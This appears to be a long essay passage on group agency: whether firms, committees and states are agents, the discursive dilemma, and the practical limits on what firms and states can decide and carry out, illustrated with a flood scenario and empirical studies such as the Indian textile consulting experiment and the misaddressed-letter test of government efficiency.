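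The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. If members report probabilities instead, the group can average them without becoming inconsistent. If each "yes" counts as a probability of one and each "no" as zero, the committee gives $p$ and $q$ a probability of two-thirds each and "$p$ and $q$" a probability of one-third. It could then decide whether a one-in-three chance justifies evacuating. This works well when people can put numbers on their views, but a court still has to announce a verdict and give reasons for it.

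### Why individuals don't have this limit

The theorem assumes perfectly rational members, so giving them more time, memory or computing power would not remove the problem. Giving the group more options would not remove it either. Dora, Emil and Farid agree exactly on what would justify an evacuation, unlike the two Milwaukee agencies that Simon studied, which lacked a common measure of success.

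The difficulty arises because a group agent is made up of other agents. Unlike a person's neurons, a group's members have their own judgments about the levee, so the group has to consider whether it treats them fairly and whether they will vote sincerely. Courts, parliaments and cooperatives have good reason to give members' judgments equal weight, and the limit affects such groups most. A firm can avoid it by following its founder's orders, but then it ignores everyone else. The theorem therefore allows a group agent to be consistent, but only if it is less responsive to its members than simple majority voting would be.

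### Whether only the members act

In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. On his view, responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originates it by forming the intention and carrying it out with their own body. A corporation acts only through the bodies of its members, who control them, so its acts originate in its members.

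List compares a group's members to parts of a body. The muscles and the cerebellum contribute to everything a person does, but the person is the one who acts. He argues that this would still be true if another agent took over the cerebellum's job. Velasquez would probably object that the new agent had become responsible for its share of what the person does.

Hess (2014), in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, offers a more useful test. Members act on a company's commitments if they would have acted differently without those commitments, even if they don't know what the commitments are. A clerk at the pump manufacturer may release pumps to the hospital only because the form puts emergency services first, and whoever replaces the clerk will do the same. The company's structure explains this regularity better than either clerk's intentions do. Velasquez is still right that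 the clerk could have refused, so the structure doesn't excuse the people inside it.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a Channel ferry, sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Pettit uses the case to argue for holding companies responsible in their own right. List agrees with the conclusion but warns that the gap between the harm and individual responsibility doesn't prove it on its own, because a harm may sometimes exceed what anyone is responsible for.

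A related view is that a group's aims are just its members' aims. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. This is plausible for a social class, which has no procedure for making decisions. It fails for the company considering the electrocution guard, because the premise-based procedure leads the company to buy the guard although no member thinks it should.

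The example refutes the simplest kind of reduction, in which a group's view on a question is some summary of its members' views on the same question. A more complex reduction is still possible, because anyone who knows the voting rule and the members' views on the premises can work out the group's decision. List replies that social scientists often can't give such an account or wouldn't find it satisfactory. Economists explain firms as agents that pursue profit, and some theorists of international relations explain states as agents that pursue strategic goals. List argues that if the best explanations require group agents, we have provisional reason to think they exist, just as physicists have reason to believe in fields they can't see.

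### Whether group agents are fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, denies that explanations of group behaviour need group agents. Moen takes from Pettit three ways a group agent might be a fiction. It might be a figure of speech, as Quinton thought; a device for letting someone speak for many, as Hobbes thought when he took the majority's voice as the voice of all; or a convenient assumption in a model.

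Pettit rejects all three views. The discursive dilemma is his main reply to Hobbes, because a majority can't speak for a group if it contradicts itself. A group that wants to be consistent must sometimes correct its members' combined judgments, and Pettit and List see this as evidence that it has a mind of its own. Against the third view, Pettit follows Dennett and argues that if treating a group as an agent reliably makes sense of its behaviour, nothing about its agency is fictional.

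Moen accepts that majority votes can contradict each other but argues that individuals still control the result. If Emil sets the emergency committee's agenda, he can block the evacuation by putting only that question to a vote. If he doesn't control the agenda, he can vote insincerely on a premise, as Farid could. List and Pettit compare reducing a group to its members with reducing a person to neurons, but neurons don't act strategically as group members can.

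Insincere voting can even give a group a belief that all its members think is false. Suppose Dora, Emil and Farid all believe that the levee will fail, but Emil and Farid expect the road to flood and want to prevent an evacuation. Neither knows how the others will vote, so to be safe each also votes that the levee will hold. The committee's official belief is now that the levee will hold, although no member believes it. An observer who treated the committee as a single agent would wonder how it had missed the evidence, because only the members' motives explain the result.

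That case is persuasive, but it doesn't show that group agency is always a fiction. Moen explains some results by supposing that the members cared most about the premises, and others by supposing they cared most about the conclusion. If the only evidence for those preferences is the result itself, the explanation would fit any result, which is like Dennett's objection to treating a lectern as an agent. Members also need some idea of how others will vote before they can manipulate a decision with confidence. List accepts that some questions, including those about internal strategy, require looking inside the group.

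A group's agency may therefore be more real the better its procedures resist manipulation by its members. A company whose decisions pass through dozens of departments is a better candidate for agency than a committee of three under a cunning chair, because no single person can easily steer the company's decisions. Moen argues elsewhere that ascribing agency to groups doesn't help to predict or explain what they do, but doesn't deny that it may be right to hold some groups responsible.

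Pauer-Studer (2016) accepts that groups can be agents, but argues in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* that List and Pettit's account of them is incomplete because it doesn't connect how a group agent functions with the standards that apply to it. She proposes a constitutive account, which treats those standards as part of what it is to be an agent, as Korsgaard does for individuals.

### Whether groups are puppets

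Even a real agent might lack control over what it does. Hess describes a common worry that corporations, governments and militaries are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". The philosopher Ish Haji argued more narrowly in 2006 that collectives face an "uphill battle" to count as the ultimate originators of their actions.

Hess replies that a company can act on its own beliefs and desires and respond to reasons. Suppose a company with a good environmental record adopts a practice that turns out to be destructive. Reports and costs pile up in different departments, and each department makes small changes. Over time the company returns to its earlier standards, although perhaps nobody intended or even noticed this. By contrast, Hess argues, a belief that someone imposes on a company in violation of its existing commitments would not be the company's own, just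 as a belief implanted through brainwashing or hypnosis would not be a person's own.

This is a good answer to the idea that a company is just its executives' puppet. As Hess points out, new chief executives usually change a company slowly and have to work with the structures they inherit. The answer is much less convincing for a shell company or a government that takes orders from a foreign embassy. By Hess's standard, such groups really are puppets, because their commitments come from outside.

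List observes that Hess says little about whether a group could have acted otherwise. He argues that groups can meet all three of his own conditions for free will. Groups are intentional agents if the social sciences can't explain them in any other way. They also have alternatives in the agential sense, since a state can launch a military operation or refrain.

List argues that a group meets the third condition, causal control, because the group's intention makes the difference to what happens, while no single member's intention does. If a board votes six to three to enter a new market, the company would still go ahead if any one director switched sides, but not if the board had not formed the intention. In the case of the electrocution guard, no member shares the intention that leads to the purchase. After a vote of five to four, one director in the majority could have changed the result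 by switching sides, but List allows that causes can then operate at both the group and individual levels.

Against Haji, List argues that nobody has ultimate control, meaning control over everything that led up to their choice. If free will required it, people would lack free will too. This argument works, because a standard that no human meets can't show that groups are worse off than people. But as List acknowledges, it will not persuade anyone who doubts that groups are agents in the first place.

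The three conditions are less effective at ruling out groups that another agent controls. Suppose the foreign embassy dictates a resolution and the cabinet adopts it. The government would act if the cabinet adopted the resolution and not otherwise, so it passes the test of causal control. It may also have alternatives, because nothing in its own beliefs and goals rules out refusing. List's account answers the worry that a group's parts determine what it does, but not the worry that another agent dominates it. Hess's distinction between a group's own commitments and imposed ones addresses the second worry better.

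The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum explicitly requires free agents to be free from domination. As Lampert (2021) reports, they must choose their ends without being subject to another person's control, and nobody else may destroy or seize their means. Lampert doubts that all of this account fits groups and argues that a formal group agent must be a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's term for an agent that acts on its desires without caring which of them move it.

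Militaries don't fit easily with Applbaum's requirement, because governments deliberately set a military's ends. The company of engineers didn't choose to defend the town, and in that respect it was no freer than the embassy's cabinet. But nobody ordered it to leave the levee whenever someone called for help, so that failure was the company's own.

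## Limits on what firms can decide and carry out

A firm that can act as a single agent still has to find out about a problem, agree on a response and get its staff to carry it out. Suppose a sales clerk at the pump manufacturer hears from a customer that the river is rising. The news has to reach the directors, they have to combine it with other reports, and warehouse staff have to load the lorries. The firm can fail at any of these points, even if everyone in it is competent.

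### What reaches managers

A group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh did the classic work on the early stages, studying organisations between the late 1940s and the early 1960s. *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) reports that they complained that standard economics paid too little attention to the institutional and cognitive constraints on behaviour.

James March and Herbert Simon set out the group's view of attention in *Organizations* (1958). People can attend to only a few matters at once, and organisations cope by giving them routines. When a regular customer reorders, the staff check the customer's credit, pick the pumps and book a lorry without having to work out afresh how to fill the order. Levitt and March (1988) later wrote that organisations act more by fitting procedures to situations than by calculating which choice is best, and that routines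 reflect interpretations of the past more than expectations about the future. Later researchers have used the ideas about cognitive limits and routines more than any other part of *Organizations*. Anderson and Lemken's *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon's Organizations* examined 1,400 articles and found that about half of the references to the book since 1990 concerned these ideas.

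Routines save attention much as plans do, and they go wrong in a similar way. The clerk's order form has boxes for the model and the delivery date but none for a rising river, so the clerk may not pass that news on. Information that does get passed on can change along the way. March and Simon noticed that people often report their conclusions without the evidence behind them, and called this uncertainty absorption. If a surveyor expects the river to rise by three to five metres, the regional office may write "four metres", and the directors can't tell from the report that five was possible.

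### Where firms look for answers

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that a firm starts looking for something better than what it already does when results fall below an aspiration level. Managers base this level on the firm's past results and those of comparable firms. When results fall short, they look close to the symptom and close to current practice. If pump sales drop in the north, they question the northern sales team and adjust the northern price before they ask whether the pump is out of date. They stop looking when results are satisfactory again.

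Ketchen and Palmer (1999) found this pattern in hospitals. Those that did worse than their peers were more likely to add or drop services. The theory also implies that a firm can miss a large improvement for years if its neighbours are equally badly run, because matching their results gives it no reason to look for one.

### Conflicts that stay unresolved

Cyert and March also doubted that a firm has a single set of goals. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes their statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". They saw the firm as a political coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their differences. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea of a group agent, but their evidence supports the weaker claim that a firm can have goals on some matters and none on others.

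At the pump manufacturer, the sales department wants a full warehouse and the finance department wants a nearly empty one, because unsold pumps tie up money. According to Cyert and March, firms live with such conflicts by giving each department its own part of the problem, accepting results that are good enough for each, and dealing with competing demands one after another. Sales may promise to deliver 95% of orders within a week, while finance keeps stocks below 200 pumps. The firm can meet both targets in an ordinary month, so nobody has to decide how many late orders a smaller stock is worth. If a flood makes it impossible to meet both, the firm has no agreed way to choose between them. The Milwaukee agencies that Simon studied had the same trouble with their playgrounds.

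Departments also slant their reports to get the decision they want, and their readers learn to adjust for it. If sales expects orders for 100 pumps, it forecasts 130, because production always cuts its forecasts by a quarter. Production then plans for about 98, so the two distortions nearly cancel out. But if an honest new sales manager forecasts 100, production plans for 75. The two departments would correct this after a year of working together, but the firm may not have that long.

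Gibbons contrasts two questions from this work. Simon asked how organisations manage to be more rational than their members, which they can do by dividing up a problem too large for one person. March asked why organisations are less rational than their members, and attributed this to conflicting interests. Gibbons thinks both descriptions can be true of the same organisation but finds March's question more useful for understanding real organisations.

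### Delay in a hierarchy

Even if everyone in a firm wanted the same thing, combining their information would take time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

In a simplified version of the model, 1,024 branches each send in a report at the same time, and head office needs one combined report. One person can merge two reports into one in an hour. Every merge reduces the number of reports by one, so combining all 1,024 always takes 1,023 merges. One person working without a break would need about six weeks.

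A larger staff can work in parallel. With 512 people, each merges one pair in the first hour, which leaves 512 reports. Half of the staff then merge those into 256, and so on until one report remains after ten rounds. With fewer people, each first merges an equal share of the reports into one, and the staff then combine the results in pairs.

| Staff | Rounds spent on own share | Rounds spent combining | Total rounds |
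|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 0 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| 256 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 512 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The first 31 extra people save 987 hours. Doubling the staff from 256 to 512 saves one hour, and hiring more saves nothing. A merged report can cover at most twice as many branches as the broadest possible report from the round before, so after $t$ rounds no report can cover more than $2^t$ branches. Nine rounds are never enough, because $2^9$ is only 512.

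Information ages while an organisation processes it. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, study how this delay affects an organisation as it grows. A larger organisation can spread its risks and share information and costs, but its processing delays mean that its decisions use less recent information. Van Zandt uses a related model in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* and finds that a hierarchy can grow larger if lower offices take some decisions. Its growth is still limited, because the top office eventually costs more to run than its information processing is worth. The best size for a hierarchy is smaller when the environment changes faster.

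These models suit calculations that people can split up in any way, such as adding up sales or finding the branch with the lowest stock. Deciding whether the hospital matters more than the waterworks can't be split up this way, because somebody has to consider both together. The merging example also assumes that all 512 people do their part honestly.

### Between the order and the act

Gibbons quotes a 1938 rule from the executive Chester Barnard that good organisations don't issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Most economic models have left out orders and assumed that whatever the boss chooses happens. In a real firm, the owners rely on managers who rely on employees, and each group has its own interests. For example, a manager who owns a tenth of the company loses only ten cents of every dollar the company wastes on a grander office.

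Economists call the resulting losses, including what the owners spend on preventing them, agency costs. "Agent" here has its older sense of someone who acts for another, as in "secret agent". The costs can be large even when nobody steals anything. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) studied family-owned weaving firms near Mumbai with average sales of $7.5 million a year. Their plant managers could typically spend only about $250 without a director's signature. Many decisions had to wait for directors, who were short of time.

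When consultants helped some of these plants keep daily records of stock, quality and output, the owners delegated more, although the consultants had given no advice about delegation. The records made it harder for a manager to steal cloth without the owner noticing. An owner might then visit three days a week instead of every day, and let the manager hire weavers and award small bonuses. The old arrangement had wasted the owners' time, but it was a sensible precaution when they couldn't monitor their managers.

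The economist Bengt Holmström, whom Gibbons quotes, concluded after 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms can be very harmful, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. If the warehouse staff earned a bonus for each pump they shipped, for example, they would have reason to send the small ones first. Cyert and March thought that managers instead hold a coalition together largely through promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. Such promises get things done, but they restrict what the dean can do later.

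### Charter, law and finance

Some of a firm's limits are written in its charter and internal rules, which define its purpose and who can make commitments on its behalf. The law and its lenders add other conditions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit gives the example of officers who agree to repay a debt on a fixed schedule. If they followed the company's rules, unhappy shareholders can't later say that the officers mistook the company's intentions. The company is committed to years of repayments, with money it could have used for other things.

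The same rules also help a company last. Shareholders can sell their shares but can't take their capital out of the business, and Pettit regards this asset lock-in as the main difference between a corporation and a partnership. The company is also safe if a shareholder goes bankrupt. A corporation can therefore carry on with the work even if its shareholders panic in the first week of the flood, whereas a partnership may lose its money when panicked members leave.

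The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that a collective can object to a demand if meeting it would violate the collective's constitutional constraints, the rules that establish it and set its powers. Suppose the town asks a charitable foundation to buy pumps, but the foundation's charter allows it to spend money only on schools. The trustees have the money and may personally want to help. But if they bought the pumps, it is doubtful that the foundation itself would have acted, because the rules that make the trustees' decisions the foundation's decisions don't cover this one. The trustees would be in the same position as the directors who agreed in a pub to drive pumps to the hospital and then did so.

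This gives collectives an excuse that individuals lack, and they can abuse it. Members can often amend a constitution, so the town could fairly ask the foundation to change its charter before the next flood, even if it can't ask for the pumps today. A company that wrote a convenient restriction into its own rules has a weaker excuse than one bound by rules it can't change. Most businesses could seldom use the excuse at all. In *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarise the political theorist David Ciepley's argument that charters long ago lost their power to keep companies in line with the public interest. Ciepley also thinks that fines often fail to deter misconduct, and he recommends changing how companies are governed.

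Mansell and colleagues also describe a puzzle from the philosopher Garrath Williams. If being less able to respond to moral reasons makes an agent less responsible, a company with second-rate executives and lax regulators is less to blame for its misdeeds than a well-run one. Williams finds this result strange and argues that good regulation helps make companies capable of acting responsibly. He seems right about limits a company could have removed, such as bad management, but his argument doesn't answer Collins's objection where the limit is a lack of authority.

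### An experiment in Indian textile plants

How much firms lose through such limits is hard to measure, because well-managed firms may do better for other reasons. A randomised experiment with the weaving firms near Mumbai largely avoids this problem. Researchers offered free consulting to 66 firms, and 17 of them, with 28 plants between them, agreed. Firms that refused mostly said that they needed no help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week.

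According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, consultants spent a month assessing management at the plants and recommending changes. They then spent four months helping the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms adopt practices from a list of 38, such as maintaining machines regularly, keeping the floor tidy and recording defects by type. The other six firms got only the assessment and recommendations.

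The practices were ordinary ones, such as cataloguing yarn. On average, the plants held about four months' stock of yarn, and their records were so poor that managers often didn't know what they had. Once staff had catalogued the yarn, they could send samples to the firm's designers, who used up old stock in new cloth.

Defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4% in the plants that got the extra help. Bloom and colleagues reported in 2013 that productivity rose by 17% in the first year and that the firms had opened more plants within three years. J-PAL puts the gain in profit at about $325,000 per plant per year, an estimate based on the improvements in quality, stock and output because the owners wouldn't show the researchers their accounts. The sample is small, and the firms had volunteered. But consultants visited and took measurements in both groups of plants, so the attention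 alone can't easily explain the difference.

Bloom and colleagues think that firms had ignored these practices mainly because they lacked information. Some managers had never heard of the practices. Others knew they could record defects but saw no point, because their cloth, though very poor by international standards, was as good as that of other local firms. Cyert and March would have predicted this of managers who base their aspiration level on how their neighbours perform.

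Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, however, because the comparison plants received recommendations too. The experiment measured the value of four months' help in carrying them out. Owners may not have believed the recommendations until they saw results, or they may have believed them but never found the time to act on them.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment and reported what they found in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices adopted during the experiment, but they still used significantly more of them than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. The firms had therefore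 improved their decisions, but part of the improvement depended on particular people staying and paying attention. Many of the new practices did not survive a change of manager, which in Millgram's terms is an interruption.

### When an apparent failure makes sense

The experiment with the weaving firms is evidence against explaining their practices by cost. Economists have long suspected that practices which look bad to outsiders are reasonable given the costs. If wages are low, for example, it may be cheaper to pay people to mend faulty cloth than to prevent the faults. But the changes cost less than $3,000 per firm, and even at the roughly $250,000 that the firms would have had to pay for the consultants, the estimated gain would have covered the bill within a year. The owners also copied the practices to plants outside the experiment, which they probably would not have done if mending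 had been the better policy.

A stronger reply concerns directors' time. The consulting took about a day a week from directors, who all belonged to the owning family and didn't trust outsiders enough to delegate. For a family already working at its limit, turning down the consultants may have been reasonable, given what it knew. Scarce managerial time also helps explain why the worst firms hadn't been driven out by competition, since the better ones couldn't easily expand to replace them.

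Gibbons extends this kind of reply to organisations in general. Much that looks stupid in them may be the best people can do when they can't write complete contracts with one another. He describes a model by the economist Michael Powell in which bosses who control more decisions attract more lobbying from their staff. A rule that ignores useful information, such as promotion strictly by seniority regardless of merit, can then be worth having because it leaves staff with nothing to lobby for.

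Both kinds of failure occurred in the weaving firms. The owners kept decisions to themselves because they feared theft, which was a real cost, and they stopped when better records made theft easier to detect. They also tolerated heaps of unidentified yarn because they hadn't realised that the heaps were costing them money.

### What AI tools have changed

AI tools can help with the second kind of failure by spreading knowledge within a firm. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. By comparison, the Indian plants had needed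 consultants on site for months to pass on good practice.

Changing how people work together has been harder. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues describe an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in the number or kind of tasks people did. A worker can answer email faster without anyone's permission, but dropping a weekly report requires the agreement of whoever reads it. Both experiments used much weaker tools than those available in late 2026, so the size of the gains is out of date, but the need for agreement is less likely to have changed.

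Delay should shrink the most. If software merges two reports in a minute, a single program can get through the 1,023 merges in about 17 hours, and 512 copies can finish in ten minutes, one for each of the ten rounds still needed. But the software would still be merging whatever the departments had chosen to report, including the sales forecast of 130.

Firms may also have to change their management before they can make much use of the technology. In the Indian plants, computer use rose sharply after the consultants arrived, mainly because the plants needed computers to record and analyse defects. Until then, many plants had kept too few records for a computer to be much help.

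## Limits on what states can do

The government in the flood had no officials or buses in the valley it wanted to evacuate, whereas the directors of the pump manufacturer can walk to their warehouse and see whether anyone is loading the lorries. Much of the research on the limits of states concerns this lack of reach. Some theorists, however, deny that the state itself ever decides anything, and they attribute the weakness to someone other than the state.

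### Whether a state is an agent

List and Pettit count states among the groups that can have beliefs and goals of their own. The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt defends this view of states in *The state as person in international theory* (2004). Scholars in his field constantly write about what states want and believe, but he finds that most of them, if pressed, call this a useful fiction. Like List, Wendt takes the success of explanations that attribute purposes to states as evidence that states really have them.

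For Wendt, a full psychological person has purposes, is an organism and has experiences. He thinks that if everything is ultimately physical, a state has purposes but no experiences, and is at most a superorganism, like a beehive.

Wendt's main opponents hold that a state's purposes are just its members' purposes. On Bratman's version, roughly, a group intends something when its members each intend it and know that the others do too. Wendt replies that people may take part in a war they don't support, because they fear punishment or want to avoid conflict. He adds that a state can keep its identity after its whole population has turned over. He also argues that no individual can intend to wage a war, because people can't intend what they can't control and no individual controls a war. This last argument is the weakest, since people often intend to do their part in something they expect others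 to join. The argument from unwilling participants is stronger, because a state can be trying to do something that many of the people carrying it out don't want.

*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, expresses doubt that any state is the perfect corporate agent he describes. This is not a serious objection to state agency, because agency does not have to be perfect. A state with muddled aims and disobedient officials can still be a limited agent.

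The political theorist Sean Fleming, in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, offers a different account, based on Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes observed that a bridge, which does nothing itself, can have rights and obligations if someone has the authority to act in its name. In theatrical terms, the bridge is the character and its overseer is the actor. Fleming argues that the state is also a character, with no more agency than the bridge, and that it acts only through authorised representatives.

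Suppose the government borrows money for a levee and loses the next election. The new ministers never agreed to the loan, and many of the voters who elected the old ones may have died by the time it falls due, but the lender can still collect. Fleming can explain this without attributing a mind to the state, because both governments acted in the name of the same state. He doesn't think the result is fair to the people who pay, and one of his examples is young Greeks, who bear the cost of earlier governments' debts.

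In *Reply to Critics*, Fleming insists that the will of Hobbes's state can't differ from the will of its sovereign. This is easy to accept when the sovereign is one person, but Fleming drops Hobbes's requirement of a single supreme representative, and modern states act through parliaments, courts and ministries. Together, these bodies can commit the state to a combination of policies that none of them wanted. Predicting what the state will do next therefore requires knowing how its procedures combine their decisions, a question that theories of group agency address.

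Fleming wants to explain who is liable, and his account works well for debts and treaties. It helps less with limits, because it treats the state as a character, like Robin Hood, and a character has no capacities of its own to fall short. On Fleming's view, the shortage of buses in the valley is the government's problem, although the state may have to pay for it.

### Recognition without means

A state's legal status is separate from its ability to govern. Wendt cites Taiwan, which controls its territory but lacks general recognition, and Somalia, which had recognition when he wrote but did not control its territory.

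Robert Jackson (1987), in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, argued that decolonisation had created many states like Somalia, especially in Africa. He called them quasi-states because they had negative sovereignty, a right to independence that other states respected, but had not yet shown much positive sovereignty, the internal capacity to govern effectively. Older states had generally had to show they could govern before others recognised them. The new ones had their borders guaranteed. In 1964, members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the frontiers each had at independence. "Quasi-state" is a loaded term because it measures former colonies against a standard their colonisers had set, but the distinction between the two kinds of sovereignty doesn't depend on it.

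Toni Erskine's *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001) uses Jackson's distinction to ask who should act in an international crisis. A call to rescue people achieves little unless it names somebody who can respond. Erskine argues that institutions, including states, can be moral agents, meaning they can deliberate and act, and so respond to ethical demands. But to have a particular duty, an institution also needs conditions that would let it carry that duty out. Erskine uses states that are sovereign only in name to show why these conditions matter.

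On this account, the government in the flood is still an agent, though a weak one. Fleming mentions two more extreme cases, Poland and Ethiopia, which each lost all their territory to annexation and almost all their recognition abroad. He argues that both states survived for years because representatives kept speaking and acting in their names. Fleming wouldn't call either state an agent, but a government in exile that holds meetings, keeps to a policy and signs agreements seems to meet List's conditions, even if it can't govern at home.

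Some quasi-states lack institutions as well as means. According to GSDRC's *States and quasi-states*, a summary of a chapter from Jackson's later book, most former colonies had no established institutions that could restrain the people in office and outlast them. This does threaten agency, because if every policy disappears with the minister who adopted it, an observer could predict more by studying each minister than by looking for the state's aims. Buses from abroad would strengthen the flood government at once, but they wouldn't help a country like this keep a policy after a change of president. Its debts would survive, though, so if a ruler borrowed in the state's name and fled with the money, the next ruler would owe it.

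Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. If so, the government had no duty to empty the valley that day. It still had duties it could perform, such as warning people by radio, asking a neighbouring country for buses and letting the foreign drivers in. If the two governments could clear the valley together, they may have shared a duty to try that neither had alone. The principle concerns what someone can do at a given time. Ministers who sold the buses last year to pay for a parade can truthfully say that they can't evacuate anyone now, but they could have kept the buses and are to blame for selling them.

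### How far an order travels

The flood government lacked what is usually called state capacity, the ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) explains state capacity by distinguishing two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

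Mann illustrates this with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the victim is nearby, though people out of her sight are fairly safe. A modern democratic government can't behead anyone on a whim, but it can tax people's wages before they receive them, which no state could do before about 1850. These two kinds of power vary independently, so Mann distinguishes four types of state by whether each is high or low.

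| | Rulers must negotiate | Rulers can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders travel badly** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Imperial, such as ancient Egypt and Rome |
| **Orders travel well** | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies | Authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

The flood government belongs in the top row regardless of its constitution. A decree seizing every bus in the country would increase the government's despotic power, but it wouldn't move anyone if the drivers never heard about it.

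Mann lists some techniques that extend a state's reach: dividing work between specialised branches, writing, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and messages. Groups outside the state can use these techniques too. For example, the roads that tax collectors take to the provinces also let petitioners and rebels travel the other way. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* makes a similar point about the modern United States, where infrastructure can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civic groups ways to contest what the state does.

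Mann thinks the authoritarian states probably gave up some reach into society in exchange for the freedom to act without its consent. He claims that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He says this in passing and gives no figures, and the Soviet case is debatable. The trade-off is still plausible, because people who had some say in a decision are less likely to hide from the officials who enforce it.

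### What a state can see

Even with plenty of buses, the government would need to know where to send them. If its register lists people by the village where they were born, it will send too many to the old hill villages and too few to the new estate beside the river. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), calls a society legible to a state when officials who have never visited a place can tell from records who lives there, what they own and what they produce. The book, as quoted in First Things' *Legibility*, describes the premodern state as "partially blind". It lacked a common measure for combining what it knew into an overall view, so its interventions were often crude and self-defeating.

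According to Understanding Society's *Scott's social imagination* (2010), Scott came to the idea by wondering why states always seemed hostile to people who move around. In Southeast Asia, hill peoples who cleared new plots every few years were in constant tension with valley kingdoms based on rice-growing. A rice field stays where it is, so an official can measure it once and tax it every year.

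States made people and property easier to record by assigning permanent surnames, standardising weights and measures, and drawing maps that showed who owned each piece of land. Scott compares these records to abridged maps, which leave out whatever the official doesn't need. Problems arise when a state remakes a place to match the map. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters from the late eighteenth century onwards measured a forest only by the timber it would yield, and then planted rows of a single species that were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood, which kept the soil fertile but did not appear in their tables.

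So a state can act reliably only on what it has recorded, and recording something can damage it. But people aren't necessarily better off when the state can't see them. The economist Brad DeLong makes this point in reply to Scott in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), with the example of the sixth-century emperor Justinian. Soldiers who should have been guarding the frontier had become private enforcers for great landlords, and they beat tenants who caused displeasure. Justinian objected, but one of those landlords, Flavius Apion, also headed his bureaucracy, so the emperor would have had to rein in Apion through Apion's own staff. With better records, Justinian might have known exactly how many soldiers he had lost, but he would still have needed people outside that staff to act against Apion.

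### Letters to streets that did not exist

State capacity is hard to measure with surveys, because people asked to rate their government mix up how well it works with whether they like its policies. Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) used a simpler test in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*. Between December 2010 and February 2011, they posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the country's five largest cities. Each address had a real city and, where one existed, a real postcode, but an invented business and street. The envelopes also had a return address in New Hampshire and a request to send the letter back if it was undeliverable.

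Every country in the sample had signed an international convention that required its post office to return the letters within a month of their arrival, at the sending country's expense. The researchers waited a year after posting the last letter.

| Countries by income | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 60% | 126 |
| Upper middle | 67% | 43% | 196 |
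| Lower middle | 56% | 30% | 246 |
| Low | 32% | 9% | 336 |

The averages in the last column count letters that never came back as arriving on the final day. Of all the letters, 59% came back, and 35% came back within 90 days. Twenty-one countries returned all ten, including Canada and Norway but also Uruguay, Barbados and Algeria, and sixteen returned none. Countries that returned most of their letters didn't always do so quickly. In the full country results from Chong and colleagues, Britain returned nine of its ten letters but only two within 90 days.

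Legibility helps to explain the differences. Some countries' postal databases list street names, so a sorting machine can spot a false address at once, but others list only towns, so a person has to notice it. Post offices with more detailed databases returned far more letters per worker, as did those in countries that hire officials on merit. Higher public-sector pay relative to the rest of the economy made no detectable difference. Countries with better private management also had better post offices, which suggests that some of the same problems hold back both firms and governments. These results compare countries at one time, and Chong and colleagues accept that such comparisons can't establish causes. Some of the results for management weakened or disappeared when the researchers took account of income or college education.

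The researchers argue against the idea that poor countries are right not to bother returning strangers' misaddressed letters. The United States was paying for the returns, and among countries with the same income, those with more democratic and less corrupt governments returned more letters. If returning letters were a waste of effort, we would expect better governments to return fewer.

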